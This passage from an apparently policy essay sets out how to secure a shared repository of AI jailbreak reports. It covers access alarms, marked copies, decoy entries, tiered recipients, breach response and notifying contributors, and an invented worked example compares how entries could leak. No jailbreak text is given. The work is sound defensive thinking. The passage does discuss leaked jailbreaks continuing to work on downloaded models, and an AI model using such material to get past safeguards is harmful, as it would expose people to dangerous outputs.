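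The larger expense is the staff who respond to alarms. If 200 people each open ten entries a day and the system wrongly flags 1% of reads, it will raise 20 false alarms a day. People soon start to ignore alarms that come that often. Letting each person read fewer entries would reduce false alarms and slow a thief, but it would somewhat inconvenience researchers who compare many jailbreaks.

### Sending copies to other organisations

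**Marking copies.** In 2012, distinctive data in code on a Chinese website showed that the code came from a flaw report to Microsoft, not from independent discovery. Marks would not have helped against Buckeye if, as Symantec believes, the group captured an NSA tool in use and built its own version. Jailbreaks are hard to mark without stopping them from working, so it makes more sense to mark the summaries, whose wording can vary freely between copies.

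The repository could also plant decoys, entries that look like jailbreaks but exist nowhere else. If somebody sent one to a hosted model, the developer would know that the store had leaked, perhaps months before any other sign. This takes almost no extra effort once a developer screens for the decoys, but real users of the store must be able to recognise them. The decoys would not expose a thief who attacked only downloaded models.

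**Tiering recipients.** Microsoft now gives partners that must report vulnerabilities to a government only general information, six hours before a patch. If DPTech had been in that tier in 2012, it could not have leaked a proof of concept before the patch. Tiering protects least against leaks from the most trusted group. Before the Exchange attacks of 2021, Microsoft sent details of the vulnerabilities to its top tier first, so any partner that leaked them at that stage would have been in the top tier.

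Tiered access disadvantages recipients in the lower tiers and the people they protect. The Frontier Model Forum advises organisations to decide in advance which parties need which kinds of information. Otherwise some recipients get reports they can't use, and others miss warnings they need. By that standard, a developer would get the text of a jailbreak that worked on one of its models, and a government assessing risks would usually get a score.

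A repository should also copy the EU's rule about insecure recipients and stop sending material to a member that has just suffered a breach until the member shows it has fixed the problem. The rule only works if members admit to breaches, and the prospect of losing access gives them a reason not to. The penalty for hiding a breach should therefore be much heavier than the temporary loss of access.

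### Preparing for exposure

**Preparing a response.** The CIA built hacking tools without preparing mitigation packages in case outsiders learned of them. Preparation can help, as when the NSA's private warning led Microsoft to release a patch before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, although this did not prevent WannaCry.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends response playbooks, tested procedures for alerting senior staff and existing relationships with outside parties. It also warns that a duty to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them. A repository's response plan would include filters ready to switch on, a current contact at every affected developer, a deadline for telling the public and the name of the person who can withdraw a hosted model.

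Keeping the filters ready takes regular work, because the models and the collection both change. Switching them all on at once could also block many harmless requests, as Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 did on a smaller scale. Developers could reduce the disruption by first switching on the filters for the most severe entries, if they had tested the filters in advance.

**Notifying contributors.** Microsoft did not tell the public or two senior US cybersecurity officials that intruders had accessed its bug database in 2013. Notifying the researchers who had reported the flaws could have helped identify misuse. A contributor to an AI repository may also know that a jailbreak works on a model the operator has never tested. Contributors could also be at risk themselves, because a stolen file could reveal their names to criminals.

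Notice to contributors would have come too late to prevent the Firefox attack, because Mozilla discovered the intruder only in the month it patched the flaw. Notifying a contributor can also tip off the thief if the contributor is careless or is the thief. Contributors might hesitate to send more findings after a breach, but they would probably hesitate longer if they learned about it from a newspaper. A repository could first tell them only that someone may have taken their report, then give the details once the affected developers have filters in place.

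### One entry and four ways to lose it

An invented entry illustrates what these measures achieve together. A researcher finds a jailbreak that works on hosted models from two developers, Harrow and Pell, and on a downloadable model called Wren. The report contains the jailbreak's text, a harmful answer about a chemical weapon and the researcher's name. The repository serves two government agencies and six developers, including the three whose models are affected.

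All eight recipients can read everything in an entry that the repository keeps whole. If the repository splits the entry, they all see a short record with the severity, the affected models and the repair status, but only the three affected developers receive the text. Two custodians must act together to open the vault that holds the text, and they send it to those developers. A coordinator keeps the researcher's name outside the repository, and a specialist checks the harmful answer and then deletes it.

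| Route | What the taker gets if the entry is whole | What the taker gets if the entry is split |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator copies files | the text, the harmful answer and the name | the short record; the text too if both custodians cooperate |
| An outsider takes over one recipient's account | the text, the harmful answer and the name | the short record; the text too if the account belongs to an affected developer |
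| An authorised recipient leaks | everything, from any of eight recipients | the text from one of three recipients; only the short record from the other five |
| Someone publishes the whole store, including the vault | everyone has the text, the harmful answer and the name | everyone has the text and the short record |

Splitting an entry helps most against leaks by recipients. Suppose 20 people at each of the eight recipients can open the whole entry, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year. With 160 readers, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 15%. If only five people at each of the three affected developers can open the text, there are 15 readers and the chance falls to about 1.5%.

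Splitting a finding between two custodians protects it from an administrator only if the custodians are independent. One person with access like the Trenchant executive's could open both parts, and so could an administrator who could reset the custodians' passwords. A thief who got into the vault would also have little need for the short record, because the jailbreak's text is useful without context.

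An outsider who got in briefly would probably see only the short record, unless they used an account belonging to one of the three affected developers. An intruder who stayed in Harrow's systems for 20 months, as F5's did, would be harder to stop, because they could reach the text whenever an engineer opened it to test a repair. If an engineer pasted the text into a chat message, the intruder could read it there without waiting for a test.

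Splitting the repository protects least against a leak that publishes everything, because the vault's contents come out too. The developers of Harrow and Pell could block the text within days, but Wren's developer could not recall the copies of Wren that people had already downloaded. The harmful answer would stay dangerous permanently, so deleting it months earlier does more good here than any of the access controls. The three developers would at least know about the leak immediately. If an administrator had sold the text quietly instead, it might have kept working against Harrow and Pell until somebody noticed it in use.
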